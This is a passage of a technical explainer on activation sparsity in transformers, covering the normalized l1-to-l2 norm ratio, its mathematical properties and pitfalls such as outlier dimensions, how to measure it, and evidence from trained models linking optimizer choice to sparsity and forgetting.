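# Activation Sparsity in Transformers: The l1 to l2 Norm Ratio and What It Suggests About Stored Knowledge

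## Linear layers, activations and forgetting

A transformer is the type of neural network behind nearly all current language models. It turns each token, a word or piece of a word, into a list of numbers and passes that list through a stack of similar processing stages called layers. An activation vector is any list of numbers that one part of the network passes to the next for one token, and each number in it is a coordinate. Activation sparsity describes how the vector's size is divided among its coordinates. A vector is sparse if a few coordinates hold most of its size and dense if the size is spread over many.

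Most of a transformer's weights, the numbers that training adjusts, are in linear layers. A linear layer computes y = Wx, where W is a matrix of weights, x is the input activation and y is the output activation. The weights in column j of W affect the output only through the coordinate x_j, so when x_j is zero they contribute nothing for that token. The activations are therefore worth examining along with the weights when studying what a layer has learned or how later training damages it. *Optimizer-Model Consistency* (Liu, Wang and Zhang, May 2026) reports that the choice of training method changes how sparse the activations are, and links the difference to how much a model forgets when it later learns something new.

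### One token through a transformer layer

Each token has a running vector, the residual stream, to which every part of the network adds its result. This vector has 1,024 coordinates in the 350-million-weight Llama-type model that Shi, Wang and Li (2026) trained from scratch in *MeqMuon*. A transformer layer consists of an attention block, which brings in information from other tokens, and an MLP block, which works on each token alone. Each block contains two linear layers.

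A normalization step scales the residual stream vector to a standard size before it enters the attention block. In Llama-type models, this step divides the vector by its root mean square and then multiplies each coordinate by a learned factor. The division does not change the vector's sparsity, but the learned factors can. The normalized vector is the input activation of the query-key-value projection, and the output activation is the query, key and value vectors concatenated.

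Next, in attention mixing, the model splits the query, key and value vectors into shorter segments, one set for each attention head. Each head takes the dot product of the token's query with its own key and with the key of each earlier token. It turns these scores into weights that sum to 1 and uses them to average the tokens' values. Queries and keys therefore affect later linear layers only through their dot products. The averaged values from all the heads, joined together, are the input activation of the attention output projection, so this input combines information from many tokens. The model adds the projection's output activation directly to the residual stream.

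A second normalization follows, and the result is the input activation of the MLP up projection, which widens the vector. In most recent open models the up projection has two halves, a gate and a value, each with its own matrix and both with the same input. Shazeer (2020), in *GLU Variants Improve Transformer*, tested this design, SwiGLU, in transformers, and *The Devil is in the Condition Numbers* (2026) lists Llama 3, DeepSeek-V2, Qwen 3 and Kimi K2 among the models that use it. With ⊙ for coordinate-by-coordinate multiplication, the whole MLP block computes

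W_down (Swish(W_gate x) ⊙ W_value x), where Swish(z) = z / (1 + e^(−z)).

The nonlinearity, Swish, leaves large positive numbers almost unchanged and pushes large negative ones almost to zero. Suppose the value half gives 2 at some coordinate. If the gate half gives 4 there, multiplying the value by the Swish of the gate gives about 7.86; if the gate half gives −4, the product is about −0.14. Gate outputs of equal size can therefore produce inputs to the next linear layer that differ in size by a factor of more than fifty. The products are the MLP block's neurons, and they form the input activation of the down projection, which narrows the vector back to the width of the residual stream. The model adds the result to the stream before the next transformer layer.

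The older MLP block had no gate, only an up matrix, a simpler nonlinearity and a down matrix. Shazeer added a third matrix for the gate and cut the number of neurons by a third to keep the parameter count and computation the same. In a model with a 768-dimensional residual stream, this meant going from 3,072 neurons to 2,048.

The widths below come from the model that Shi and colleagues trained. GPT-2-style code, such as that of Liu and colleagues, stores the query, key and value projections in one matrix, while Llama-style code uses three. Since all three projections share an input, this difference affects only how the weights are stored. The name `up_proj` in Llama-style code is misleading because it refers only to the value half of the up projection, as the equations in *Dependency-Aware Semi-Structured Sparsity of GLU Variants in Large Language Models* (2024) show.

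| Linear layer | GPT-2-style name | Llama-style name | Width of x | Width of y |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Query-key-value projection | `attn.qkv` | `q_proj`, `k_proj`, `v_proj` | 1,024 | 3 × 1,024 |
| Attention output projection | `attn.proj` | `o_proj` | 1,024 | 1,024 |
| MLP up projection | `mlp.fc_1` | `gate_proj`, `up_proj` | 1,024 | 2 × 2,736 |
| MLP down projection | `mlp.fc_2` | `down_proj` | 2,736 | 1,024 |

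At least one operation between any two linear layers can change a vector's sparsity. Liu and colleagues found that in AdamW-trained models, the input activations of one linear layer can differ considerably in sparsity from the output activations of the linear layer before it, so inputs and outputs need to be measured separately.

### Three norms

A norm is a single number that measures the size of a vector. For the vector (3, −4, 0), the l1 norm is the sum of the absolute values, 3 + 4 + 0 = 7. The l2 norm is the ordinary length, which is the square root of the sum of squares, √(9 + 16 + 0) = 5. The l-infinity norm is the largest absolute value, 4.

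The vectors (5, 0, 0) and (2.89, 2.89, 2.89) both have an l2 norm of about 5. The first has an l1 norm of 5 and an l-infinity norm of 5, while the second has an l1 norm of about 8.66 and an l-infinity norm of 2.89. At a fixed l2 norm, concentrating a vector in fewer coordinates lowers its l1 norm and raises its l-infinity norm. The ratio of l1 to l2 therefore measures sparsity, with lower values meaning sparser vectors. Liu and colleagues also divide this ratio by √d, where d is the number of coordinates, so that vectors of different widths can be compared.

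### Pretraining, fine-tuning, forgetting and interference

Pretraining, a model's first long training on general text, is like speaking Spanish for ten years. Fine-tuning, a later short training on a specific task, is like then spending three months on intensive Portuguese. By the end, the person speaks passable Portuguese, but Portuguese words turn up in their Spanish sentences. This damage to the Spanish is forgetting. It happens because the two languages overlap, so practising a word in one disturbs similar words in the other, which is called interference. Learning an unrelated skill, such as juggling, would probably not have harmed the Spanish.

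Fine-tuning uses much less text than pretraining. Liu and colleagues pretrained their small models on 8 billion tokens of web text and, in one task, fine-tuned them on at most about 105 million tokens of instructions and answers. Both stages lower the model's loss, which rises as its predictions of the next token get worse. Forgetting shows up either as a higher loss on pretraining text or as lower scores on general benchmarks. *LoRA Learns Less and Forgets Less* (2024) used benchmarks to measure how much a model retained after training on a further 20 billion tokens of programming text. The model scored 0.545 when this training changed all of its weights and 0.617, a better result, under a more restricted method called LoRA. Michael McCloskey and Neal Cohen described this kind of forgetting in 1989 as catastrophic interference. *Mitigating Forgetting in Low Rank Adaptation* (2025) reports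 a substantial drop on a model's original domain after ordinary LoRA fine-tuning, and a gain of roughly 4 percentage points from a penalty on moving away from the original model.

In a linear layer, interference means that a training update for one input changes the layer's response to another. The gradient gives the rate at which the loss changes with each weight. For a single token, the gradient of W is δxᵀ, a matrix whose entry in row i and column j is δ_i x_j, where δ holds the rate at which the loss changes with each coordinate of the output y. A plain gradient step with learning rate η, which sets the step size, subtracts ηδxᵀ from W. This shifts the output for another input x′ by −ηδ(x·x′), so for a given η and δ, the size of the shift is proportional to the magnitude of the dot product of the two inputs.

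After a gradient step on x = (5, 0, 0), the response to x′ = (0, 5, 0) does not change, because the two inputs share no coordinate. After a step on (3, 4, 0), the response to (4, 3, 0) shifts by 24/25 as much as the response to (3, 4, 0) does. Sparsity reduces this interference only if different inputs use different coordinates. Two sparse inputs that use the same coordinate interfere fully, while two inputs spread over the same coordinates may not interfere at all. For example, (3, 4, 0) and (4, −3, 0) have a dot product of zero.

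### Three optimizers and LoRA

In practice, training seldom uses the plain gradient step. The optimizer, the rule that turns gradients into weight changes, can spread an update over the matrix in a quite different pattern from δxᵀ.

AdamW keeps two running averages for every weight, one of its recent gradients and one of their squares, and moves the weight by the first divided by the square root of the second. Weights with consistently tiny gradients therefore move about as far per step as weights with consistently huge ones. AdamW also shrinks every weight by a small fixed fraction at each step. *Decoupled Weight Decay Regularization* (Loshchilov and Hutter, 2017) separated this shrinking from the gradient step, which distinguishes AdamW from the earlier Adam.

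SignSGD keeps only the sign of each gradient, so every weight moves by the same amount, up or down. Bernstein, Wang and colleagues (2018) pointed out in *signSGD* that Adam's step becomes the SignSGD step when its averaging windows shrink to zero, since a number divided by the square root of its square is its sign. Theorists therefore use SignSGD as a simple model of Adam.

*Muon* (Jordan, Jin and colleagues, 2024) introduced the Muon optimizer, which treats a weight matrix as a whole. Any matrix is a sum of pieces that each map one input direction to one output direction, with a strength called the singular value. Muon takes a running average of gradients and pushes all its singular values towards 1, so pieces with strengths of 9, 1 and 0.1 lead to steps of nearly equal size. The procedure is approximate, and *Spectral Scaling Laws of Muon* (2026) notes that directions with very small singular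 values do not reach equal size.

LoRA is a fine-tuning method that is used with an optimizer. *LoRA* (Hu, Shen and colleagues, 2021) froze the pretrained matrix W₀ and trained two thin matrices, A and B, beside it, so the layer computes W₀x + BAx. B starts at zero. For a 1,024 by 1,024 matrix and a rank of 8 (the narrow dimension that A and B share), this means training about 16,000 numbers instead of about a million.

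According to Shi and colleagues, developers pretrained Llama 2 and DeepSeek-V3 with AdamW, and DeepSeek-V4, Kimi K2 and Kimi K3 with Muon, though the Muon-trained models still used AdamW for the embedding tables and other parameters outside the hidden matrices. Muon also appears to learn rare facts better than Adam, according to *Muon Outperforms Adam in Tail-End* (2025). *LoRA vs Full Fine-tuning* (2024) found that LoRA caused less forgetting than full fine-tuning on average across its tasks, but more at large learning rates.

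### The question

If a vector's size is concentrated in a few coordinates, this may indicate how the layer stores what it learned and how easily new training overwrites it. The dot-product argument gives some support for this, but it applies only to the plain gradient step and doesn't address which coordinates different inputs use.

Liu and colleagues pretrained a GPT-2-sized model of about 123 million weights with different optimizers on the same text, then measured activation sparsity by averaging the normalized l1 to l2 ratio over the inputs and outputs of the linear layers. AdamW gave sparser activations than Muon, especially at the inputs. They proposed that AdamW in effect limits the l1 norm of a layer's inputs and Muon the l2 norm, and that fine-tuning causes less forgetting when its updates suit the activations that pretraining left behind. They described activations on pretraining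 data as "closely related to how the models store pretraining knowledge". They assumed this relation without testing it separately, so the sparsity could still be a by-product of the optimizer with little bearing on storage.

The available evidence varies in strength. The mathematics of the ratio determines what a high or low value can mean. Observations of trained models show which activations are sparse and which inputs produce them, but do not separate cause from effect. Training experiments vary the optimizer while keeping the data and architecture fixed. Theoretical analyses derive, under simplifying assumptions, when an update disturbs what a matrix already does, and fine-tuning experiments measure forgetting itself. The most direct evidence comes from experiments that impose sparsity on activations or weight updates, because they vary sparsity itself.

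## The l1 to l2 ratio as a measure of sparsity

For an activation vector x with d coordinates, the normalized l1/l2 ratio is

ρ(x) = ‖x‖₁ / (√d ‖x‖₂),

where ‖x‖₁ is the l1 norm and ‖x‖₂ is the l2 norm. Lower values mean sparser vectors. For (3, −4, 0) the ratio is 7 / (√3 × 5), or about 0.81. Multiplying a vector by a constant changes both norms by the same factor, so ρ depends on the shape of the vector and not on its size.

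The AdamW and Muon models of Liu and colleagues differed in ρ. Such a difference can have several causes, some of which have little to do with how many coordinates are active.

### Range

The upper limit comes from the Cauchy–Schwarz inequality, which says that the dot product of two vectors is never larger than the product of their l2 norms. Let s be the vector that holds the sign of each coordinate of x: +1, −1, or 0 where x is zero. Multiplying a number by its own sign gives its magnitude, so x·s = ‖x‖₁. If x has k nonzero coordinates, the l2 norm of s is √k. The inequality then gives ‖x‖₁ ≤ √k ‖x‖₂, and dividing both sides by √d ‖x‖₂ gives

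ρ(x) ≤ √(k/d) ≤ 1.

The ratio reaches 1 only if all d coordinates have the same magnitude.

The lower limit follows from squaring the l1 norm. The square is the sum of every x_i² and the cross products of the coordinates' magnitudes, which are never negative, so ‖x‖₁² ≥ ‖x‖₂² and ρ ≥ 1/√d. ρ equals 1/√d only when a single coordinate is nonzero, because only then are all the cross products zero. The residual stream in the smallest GPT-2 has 768 coordinates, so ρ ranges from 0.036 to 1.

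### Three ways to read a value

If any zeros in s are replaced with +1 or −1, ρ is the cosine of the angle between x and s, because the l2 norm of s becomes √d and x·s is still ‖x‖₁. No other vector of plus and minus ones makes a smaller angle with x, since flipping a sign in s never increases the dot product. A dense vector points towards a corner of the cube centred on the origin, and a very sparse one points along an axis. For (3, −4, 0), the angle is about 36 degrees.

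**As a count.** If k coordinates have the same magnitude c and the rest are zero, the l1 norm is kc, the l2 norm is √k·c, and ρ = √(k/d). Solving for k gives

k = dρ² = ‖x‖₁² / ‖x‖₂².

For uneven vectors, the formula gives an effective number of active coordinates, which need not be whole. For (3, −4, 0) it is 49/25 = 1.96. Lopes (2012) proposed this number in *Estimating Unknown Sparsity in Compressed Sensing*. Compressed sensing reconstructs long signals from a few measurements, and the number of measurements needed depends on how many of the signal's coordinates are nonzero. That count is usually unknown, and in real signals tiny values make every coordinate nonzero. Such tiny values change the effective number only slightly. The effective number never exceeds the true number of nonzero coordinates, and equals it only if all the nonzero coordinates have the same magnitude.

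Lopes (2015), in *Unknown Sparsity in Compressed Sensing*, gave the count a probabilistic meaning. If we pick two coordinates independently, with probability proportional to magnitude, the chance of picking the same one twice is ‖x‖₂²/‖x‖₁², and the effective count is one divided by that chance. Ecologists use the same family of formulas to count the effective number of species in a community. The formulas range from the number of nonzero coordinates, which gives small coordinates the most weight, to ‖x‖₁/‖x‖∞, which gives them the least. For (3, −4, 0) these two are 2 and 1.75, on either side of the effective count of 1.96.

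**As a measure of unevenness.** Take the magnitudes |x_i| and write μ for their mean and σ for their standard deviation. The l1 norm is dμ, and the squared l2 norm is d(μ² + σ²). Substituting these gives

ρ² = μ² / (μ² + σ²) = 1 / (1 + CV²),

where CV = σ/μ is the coefficient of variation, the spread of the magnitudes relative to their mean. So ρ depends only on how uneven the magnitudes are. *A New Family of Poisson Non-negative Matrix Factorization Methods* (2026) makes a similar point about Hoyer sparsity, a rescaled form of the ratio: it arguably measures skewness rather than sparsity.

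### Reference values

The values below are for vectors of 768 coordinates. In the Gaussian row, each coordinate is an independent draw from a bell curve centred on zero. The Laplace distribution has a sharper peak and heavier tails. The rectified Gaussian replaces negative draws with zero, as the nonlinearity in many older networks does. The random rows show typical values of ρ, which is the mean magnitude divided by the square root of the mean square. A standard Gaussian has mean magnitude √(2/π) and mean square 1, so ρ = √(2/π) ≈ 0.80. For the Laplace, ρ is 1/√2, and for the rectified Gaussian it is 1/√π.

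| Vector | ρ | Effective count dρ² | CV of magnitudes | Hoyer sparsity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All coordinates equal in size | 1 | 768 | 0 | 0 |
| Gaussian | 0.80 | 489 | 0.76 | 0.21 |
| Laplace | 0.71 | 384 | 1 | 0.30 |
| Rectified Gaussian | 0.56 | 244 | 1.46 | 0.45 |
| 10 percent equal, the rest zero | 0.32 | 77 | 3 | 0.71 |
| One nonzero coordinate | 0.036 | 1 | 27.7 | 1 |

A Gaussian vector has no zeros, but its effective count is well below 768 because its magnitudes are uneven. A fall from 0.80 to 0.71 can therefore happen without any coordinate becoming zero, because a change from a Gaussian to a Laplace distribution is enough to cause it.

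### The effect of one large coordinate

Replacing one coordinate of a 768-coordinate standard Gaussian vector with 100 raises the l1 norm from about 613 to 712. The l2 norm rises proportionally much more, from about 28 to 104, because it adds up squares. As a result, ρ falls from 0.80 to 0.25 and the effective count falls from 489 to 47.

The other 767 coordinates are as evenly spread as before, and deleting the large one brings ρ back to 0.80. The effective count of 47 describes neither the large coordinate, which holds 93 percent of the summed squares, nor the 767 ordinary ones. If the large coordinate were about 73 instead of 100, ρ would be 0.32, the same as for a vector with 77 equal coordinates and zeros everywhere else.

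Trained transformers have outlier dimensions, coordinates whose values are far larger than the others', and these are the main reason ρ is easy to misinterpret. A low average ρ can mean that each token uses few coordinates, or that the activations are dense apart from one very large coordinate.

### The same ratio in other fields

In 2004 Hoyer, in *Non-negative matrix factorization with sparseness constraints*, rescaled the ratio to run from 0 to 1, with higher values meaning sparser:

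Hoyer sparsity = (√d − ‖x‖₁/‖x‖₂) / (√d − 1) = (1 − ρ) × √d / (√d − 1).

At 768 coordinates the last factor is 1.037, so Hoyer sparsity is nearly 1 − ρ. Hoyer was representing images as sums of simpler images and wanted to control how sparse the simpler images were. On one set of face photographs, the ordinary method produced simpler images that each covered the whole face, but requiring them to be sparse produced local parts.

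*DeepHoyer* (2019) used the ratio as a training penalty for neural networks. Shrinking all the values in a vector by the same factor lowers the l1 norm without making the vector sparser, but it leaves the ratio unchanged. A penalty on the ratio therefore falls only if the relative sizes of the values change. Liu and colleagues propose that AdamW in effect limits the l1 norm of a layer's inputs, but a smaller l1 norm implies a lower ρ only if the l2 norm does not shrink by as large a proportion.

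Neuroscientists call ρ² Treves–Rolls sparseness. For firing rates r₁ to r_n, which are never negative, it is (Σr/n)² / (Σr²/n). According to *The Role of Architectural and Learning Constraints in Neural Network Models*, the formula came from a formal analysis of the capacity of neural networks. *Creative destruction*, a simulation of activity in mammal brain networks, gives its value for a standard normal distribution as 0.64, which is 0.80². Many papers use a version in which higher values mean sparser activity, such as (1 − ρ²) / (1 − 1/n) in *Bidirectional generative adversarial representation learning for natural stimulus synthesis*.

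In optimization theory, ρ² appears as the density of a gradient. Bernstein and colleagues used it to convert between the l1 norm of the gradient, which their guarantee for SignSGD limits, and the l2 norm, which standard guarantees for plain gradient descent limit. For a gradient, ρ is also the cosine of the angle between the plain gradient step and the SignSGD step. Their theory suggests that SignSGD can converge about as fast as plain gradient descent if the gradient is about as dense as its noise and the curvature of the loss. When they trained a small image classifier and measured the gradient and its noise at every epoch (full pass over the data), both were dense throughout, with densities of the same order. They did not measure the density of the curvature.

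A linear layer's weight gradient can be dense even when its input activations are sparse. For one token, the gradient is δxᵀ, where x is the input and δ is the gradient with respect to the layer's output. The l1 and l2 norms of δxᵀ are each the product of the corresponding norms of δ and x, so ρ(δxᵀ) = ρ(δ) × ρ(x), and a sparse input gives a sparse gradient. Summing over many tokens can still produce a dense gradient if their inputs use different coordinates.

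Researchers also apply the ratio to the singular values of a matrix to measure how evenly its strength is spread over directions. *Sign-Based Optimizers Are Effective Under Heavy-Tailed Noise* (2026) defines a matrix density this way, and Liu and colleagues report the same ratio for trained weights as "singular sparsity", although a higher value means a more even spread.

### Six criteria for a sparsity measure

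Hurley and Rickard (2008), in *Comparing Measures of Sparsity*, tested fifteen measures against six criteria. Four of the criteria come from research on wealth inequality, where a sparse vector corresponds to a society in which a few people own most of the money.

Since ρ² = 1/(1 + CV²), ρ falls whenever the coefficient of variation rises, which makes the criteria easy to check for ρ. The last column below starts from the vector (0, 1, 3, 5), for which ρ = 0.76.

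| Criterion | Requirement | Effect on the magnitudes | New vector and its ρ |
|---|---|---|---|
| Robin Hood | Moving size from a larger coordinate to a smaller one lowers sparsity | Same mean, smaller spread | (0, 2, 3, 4): 0.84 |
| Scaling | Multiplying by a constant changes nothing | Mean and spread grow equally | (0, 2, 6, 10): 0.76 |
| Rising Tide | Adding the same amount to every coordinate lowers sparsity | Larger mean, same spread | (1, 2, 4, 6): 0.86 |
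| Cloning | Joining a vector to a copy of itself changes nothing | Same mean, same spread | (0, 0, 1, 1, 3, 3, 5, 5): 0.76 |
| Bill Gates | Making one coordinate ever larger raises sparsity | Spread grows faster than mean | (0, 1, 3, 20): 0.59 |
| Babies | Adding zero coordinates raises sparsity | Smaller mean, larger relative spread | (0, 1, 3, 5, 0): 0.68 |

For the Bill Gates property, let t be the magnitude of the coordinate that grows, and let S₁ and S₂ be the sum and the sum of squares of the other magnitudes. Then dρ² = (S₁ + t)² / (S₂ + t²), which falls once t is larger than S₂/S₁. For the Babies property, adding a zero leaves both norms unchanged and raises d by one, so ρ shrinks to √(d/(d + 1)) times its previous value.

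So ρ meets all six criteria. This comes from calculation, since Hurley and Rickard's table covers the unnormalized ratio ‖x‖₂/‖x‖₁ and Hoyer sparsity but not ρ. The Gini index was the only one of their fifteen measures to meet every criterion, and Hoyer sparsity failed only cloning. In *Mathematics of Sparsity and Entropy*, Pastor, Mora-Jiménez and colleagues (2015) proved that −ρ, which is one case of their "core sparsity", satisfies equivalents of all six criteria. The Gini index failed cloning in their tests, but only because they multiplied it by n/(n + 1).

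One entry in Hurley and Rickard's table conflicts with this result by listing ‖x‖₂/‖x‖₁ as failing Rising Tide. Hoyer sparsity passes, and the two always rise and fall together for vectors of the same length. The conflict comes from an algebra error in their proof. With s₁ for the sum of the N magnitudes, s₂ for the sum of their squares and α for the added constant, the inequality they needed reduces to (s₁² − N s₂)(2s₁ + Nα) < 0. By Cauchy–Schwarz, the first factor is negative unless all the magnitudes are equal, so the unnormalized ratio passes too. It does fail Cloning and Babies, but multiplying it by √d, which gives 1/ρ, makes it pass both.

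Researchers disagree about how much the cloning property matters. *Sparse Activity and Sparse Connectivity in Supervised Learning* (2016) argues that it is not crucial. It would matter when comparing layers of different widths, such as a 1,024-coordinate input and a 2,736-coordinate one, but at these widths Hoyer sparsity violates it only negligibly. Cloning (0, 1, 3, 5) lowers Hoyer sparsity from 0.48 to 0.37, but cloning a Gaussian vector of 768 coordinates lowers it only from 0.210 to 0.207.

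### Comparison with other measures

The table below compares ρ with four alternatives on the same kinds of vector and on the Gaussian vector with one coordinate of 100. Kurtosis here is d Σx⁴ / (Σx²)², and top-10% energy is the share of the sum of squares that comes from the largest 10 percent of coordinates.

| Vector of 768 coordinates | ρ | Nonzero coordinates | Gini index | Top-10% energy | Kurtosis |
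|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| All equal in size | 1 | 768 | 0 | 10% | 1 |
| Gaussian | 0.80 | 768 | 0.41 | 44% | 3 |
| Laplace | 0.71 | 768 | 0.50 | 60% | 6 |
| Rectified Gaussian | 0.56 | 384 | 0.71 | 65% | 6 |
| 10 percent equal, the rest zero | 0.32 | 77 | 0.90 | 100% | 10 |
| One nonzero coordinate | 0.036 | 1 | 1.00 | 100% | 768 |
| Gaussian with one coordinate of 100 | 0.25 | 768 | 0.49 | 96% | about 660 |

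The oldest way to measure sparsity is to count nonzero coordinates, but this is of little use for models with smooth nonlinearities such as Swish, whose outputs are almost never exactly zero. Counting coordinates above a threshold avoids this problem, but the result then depends on the threshold. For example, *Sparse Coding Models Can Exhibit Decreasing Sparseness while Learning Sparse Codes* uses a threshold of 4 spikes for its recordings and also reports two Treves–Rolls measures.

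The Gini index sorts the magnitudes and weights each one by its rank. It is twice the area between the diagonal and the curve that plots the share of total size against the share of coordinates. The large coordinate raises the Gini index only from 0.41 to 0.49, because the index does not square the magnitudes. Reporting the Gini index beside ρ is therefore a simple test for outliers. If ρ is low but the Gini index is close to 0.41, a few very large coordinates are probably the cause.

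Top-k energy is easy to interpret, but it fails the Robin Hood criterion. In the vector (10, 4, 0), the largest coordinate holds 86 percent of the summed squares. Moving 2 from the second coordinate to the third gives (10, 2, 2), which is more evenly spread, but the share rises to 93 percent. ρ correctly rises from 0.75 to 0.78. Top-k energy also depends on k, and it is 100 percent for any vector with fewer than k percent active coordinates.

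Kurtosis uses fourth powers, so it reacts even more strongly to outliers than ρ does. Hurley and Rickard tested it on vectors whose coordinates were each 0 with probability p and 1 otherwise. As p increased, kurtosis barely changed until the vectors were almost all zeros, then rose sharply.

### What the ratio leaves out

Rotating a vector can change ρ without changing the vector's length. For example, rotating (5, 0) by 45 degrees gives (3.54, 3.54) and raises ρ from 0.71 to 1. A random rotation brings ρ to about 0.80 for almost any vector with 768 coordinates. A linear layer can fully compensate for such a rotation, since applying WRᵀ to Rx gives the same output as applying W to x for any rotation matrix R. Two layers can therefore produce the same outputs from inputs with very different values of ρ.

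How much this matters depends on where the vector sits in the network. The sparsity of an MLP block's neurons has a clear meaning because the nonlinearity acts on each coordinate separately, which fixes the coordinate system. The residual stream is less tied to particular coordinates, though the learned factors in the normalization steps favour some, and the optimizer can too. AdamW's steps depend on the coordinates because it rescales each weight separately, whereas an exact version of Muon's step rotates with the inputs to a layer if they are rotated.

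The ratio also does not depend on which coordinates are active, but interference between two inputs does, because it depends on their dot product. Suppose two tokens both have a value of 100 in the same coordinate and independent standard Gaussian values in the other 767. Each has ρ = 0.25, which looks sparse, but the cosine between them is about 0.93, so a plain gradient step on one would change the responses to both by almost the same amount. Without the shared coordinate, ρ would be 0.80 for each vector and the cosine would be close to zero, so these denser inputs would interfere far less.

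Averaging ρ over tokens loses the same information. If 768 tokens each activate exactly one of 768 neurons, the mean of ρ is 0.036 whether every token activates a different neuron or they all activate the same one. The tokens are completely separate in the first case and share one direction in the second.

Neuroscientists separate these cases by measuring sparseness in two ways. Population sparseness compares all the neurons' responses to one stimulus, while lifetime sparseness compares one neuron's responses to all the stimuli. *Contrast normalization contributes to a biologically-plausible model of receptive-field development*, which models cells in the visual cortex, describes the two as "surprisingly poorly correlated" for some coding schemes. In Hoyer's medical example, they differ because most diseases are rare, so each patient has few, but a single disease can cause many symptoms.

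The average that Liu and colleagues report measures population sparsity, so it does not show whether different tokens use different neurons. One could check this by averaging each coordinate's magnitude over all tokens and computing ρ for the resulting vector. This gives 1 in the imaginary model where every token has its own neuron, and 0.036 in the model where all tokens share one. A low mean ρ over tokens together with a high ρ for the averaged magnitudes indicates that activity is concentrated in different neurons for different tokens.

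### How to measure it

1. **Record both sides of each linear layer.** A hook is a function that runs whenever a layer runs and can copy its input and output. Attach one to each of the four linear layers in every transformer layer. Take the output before any nonlinearity. Measure queries, keys and values separately, and do the same for the gate and value halves of the up projection. Joining parts of different scale lowers ρ by itself. If all three parts are Gaussian but one is ten times as large as the other two, ρ for the joined vector is 0.55, not 0.80. Liu and colleagues plot the joined outputs and the separate parts.

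2. **Fix the tokens.** Run every model on the same text, preferably held-out text of the kind it saw in pretraining. Exclude padding, the filler tokens that bring short sequences to full length. Report the first token of each sequence separately, since it often has unusually large activations. Liu and colleagues do not state which tokens they included.

3. **Compute ρ for each token and then average.** Dividing the average l1 norm by the average l2 norm gives a different result, because it weights each token by its l2 norm. Suppose that one token has a single nonzero coordinate of 100 and another is a standard Gaussian vector. Their ratios are 0.036 and 0.80, with a mean of 0.42. Dividing the averaged norms gives 0.20, since the first token is more than three times as long. Whichever method a study uses, it should say so.

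4. **Check for outliers.** Recompute ρ without the largest few coordinates, or report the Gini index as well. A large change means that the original value mostly reflected those coordinates.

5. **Compare with a random baseline.** For independent Gaussian values in 768 coordinates, ρ is 0.80 with a standard deviation of about 0.008 from one vector to the next. Dividing by 0.80 gives a scale on which 1 means Gaussian. *Efficient population coding of naturalistic whisker motion in the ventro-posterior medial thalamus* uses this scale with a minus sign, after subtracting the mean of the signal. The baseline for the down projection is lower. Its input is the product of a gate and a value, and for independent factors the ratios multiply. If the gate acts like a rectified Gaussian and the value is Gaussian, the product has ρ = 0.56 × 0.80 = 0.45. A value of 0.45 at that layer is therefore what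 untrained, random weights could produce, while the same value at the input of the up projection would be far from random.

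## Which activations are sparse in trained transformers

In trained transformers, the activations inside the MLP and attention blocks are sparser than those in the residual stream, which connects the blocks. Most of the evidence comes from work on making models run faster, since a computer can skip a column of weights when the matching input coordinate is zero. Researchers in this area seldom report ρ. They count zeros, test how many small values they can delete before the model gets worse, or plot histograms, and each method gives a different number for the same vector.

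### Exact zeros in ReLU models

Many older transformers used the ReLU nonlinearity, which leaves positive numbers unchanged and replaces negative ones with zero. In *The Lazy Neuron Phenomenon*, Li, You and colleagues (2023) counted the neurons that were nonzero after ReLU, at the input to the MLP down projection. On average, 3.0 percent were nonzero in T5-Base, a text model, and 6.3 percent in ViT-B16, an image model. Each layer has 3,072 neurons, so a typical T5 token used about 92 of them. Since ρ is at most the square root of the share of nonzero coordinates, these shares correspond to a ρ of at most about 0.17 for T5-Base and 0.25 for ViT-B16.

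Training produced this sparsity. Random weights produce about as many negative values as positive ones, so half the neurons were nonzero at the start, for a ρ of about 0.56. By the end of training, the densest T5 layer had 12.0 percent nonzero neurons and the sparsest had 1.1 percent. These percentages were nearly the same on training text and held-out text, and sparsity also appeared with other optimizers.

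A low average could still mean that every token uses the same few neurons, so Li and colleagues checked about 410,000 tokens. In the first encoder layer, 93.5 percent of the neurons were active on fewer than 10 percent of the tokens, a few were active on about half, and every neuron was active on at least one. Other layers looked similar. The T5 neurons were therefore sparse in both of the neuroscientists' senses, since each token used few neurons and most neurons responded to few tokens.

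Some recent models still produce exact zeros because they use squared ReLU, which squares positive numbers and sets negative ones to zero. *BitSparse* (2026) reports that the share of zeros in a 162-million-weight model of this kind rose from about 50 percent to 82 percent during training. In Nemotron-H-8B, a much larger model, the share was 92.7 percent.

### Measuring sparsity without zeros

Most current models use Swish (also called SiLU) or GELU, a similar smooth function, so their neurons are almost never exactly zero and counting zeros is of little use. Discarding everything below a small positive threshold doesn't work either, because it would discard negative values such as −0.27, which is roughly what Swish outputs for an input of −1.

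Comparing magnitudes with a threshold solves the problem of sign, but the threshold has to suit the layer. *Comparing Sparsified MLPs and Transcoders* (2026) measured the kth-largest neuron magnitude in each layer of Qwen 3. It grew about tenfold from the early layers to the late ones, because the residual stream grows and Qwen 3 has no normalization step after the MLP block. A fixed threshold would therefore make the late layers look dense simply because their values are larger.

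*Universal Properties of Activation Sparsity in Modern Large Language Models* (Szatkowski, Będkowski and colleagues, 2025) uses a rule called top-p that adapts to each vector. It keeps the largest coordinates until their magnitudes add up to a fraction p of the l1 norm, and sets the rest to zero. For example, if p = 0.9 and the vector is (6, 3, −0.7, 0.3), which has an l1 norm of 10, the rule keeps 6 and 3 and sets the other two coordinates to zero, giving a sparsity of 50 percent. The rule needs no extra training or calibration data.

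They then lowered p until the model's accuracy fell. They call the highest sparsity at which the model kept at least 99 percent of its original accuracy the critical sparsity. Across Gemma 3, Llama 3.1 and 3.2, and Qwen 2.5 models, the input of the down projection generally tolerated the most sparsity. The input of the up projection tolerated about as much as the outputs of its gate and value halves, except in the largest models, where the gate output tolerated more than the other two.

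The study gives exact values for LLaDA-8B, a model that writes a whole passage at once and refines it in steps. Its critical sparsity averaged 68 percent when the rule applied only to the down projection's inputs, and 57 percent when it also applied to the up projection's inputs. How sparse these inputs look can depend heavily on the task. For the down projection alone, critical sparsity was 51 percent on WinoGrande, which tests what pronouns refer to, and 83 percent on PIQA, which tests everyday physical reasoning.

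Luo, Song and colleagues (2025), in *Sparsing Law*, measured sparsity by each neuron's contribution to the output of the MLP block. A neuron contributes its column of the down matrix multiplied by its value, so a small activation can matter if its column is large. The method works as follows:

1. Delete the neurons whose contributions have an l2 norm below a threshold.
2. Divide the l2 norm of the deleted contributions' sum by the l2 norm of the block's full output. This is the relative error.
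3. Choose each layer's threshold so that all layers have the same relative error.
4. Raise that error until the model's perplexity on held-out text is 1 percent higher.

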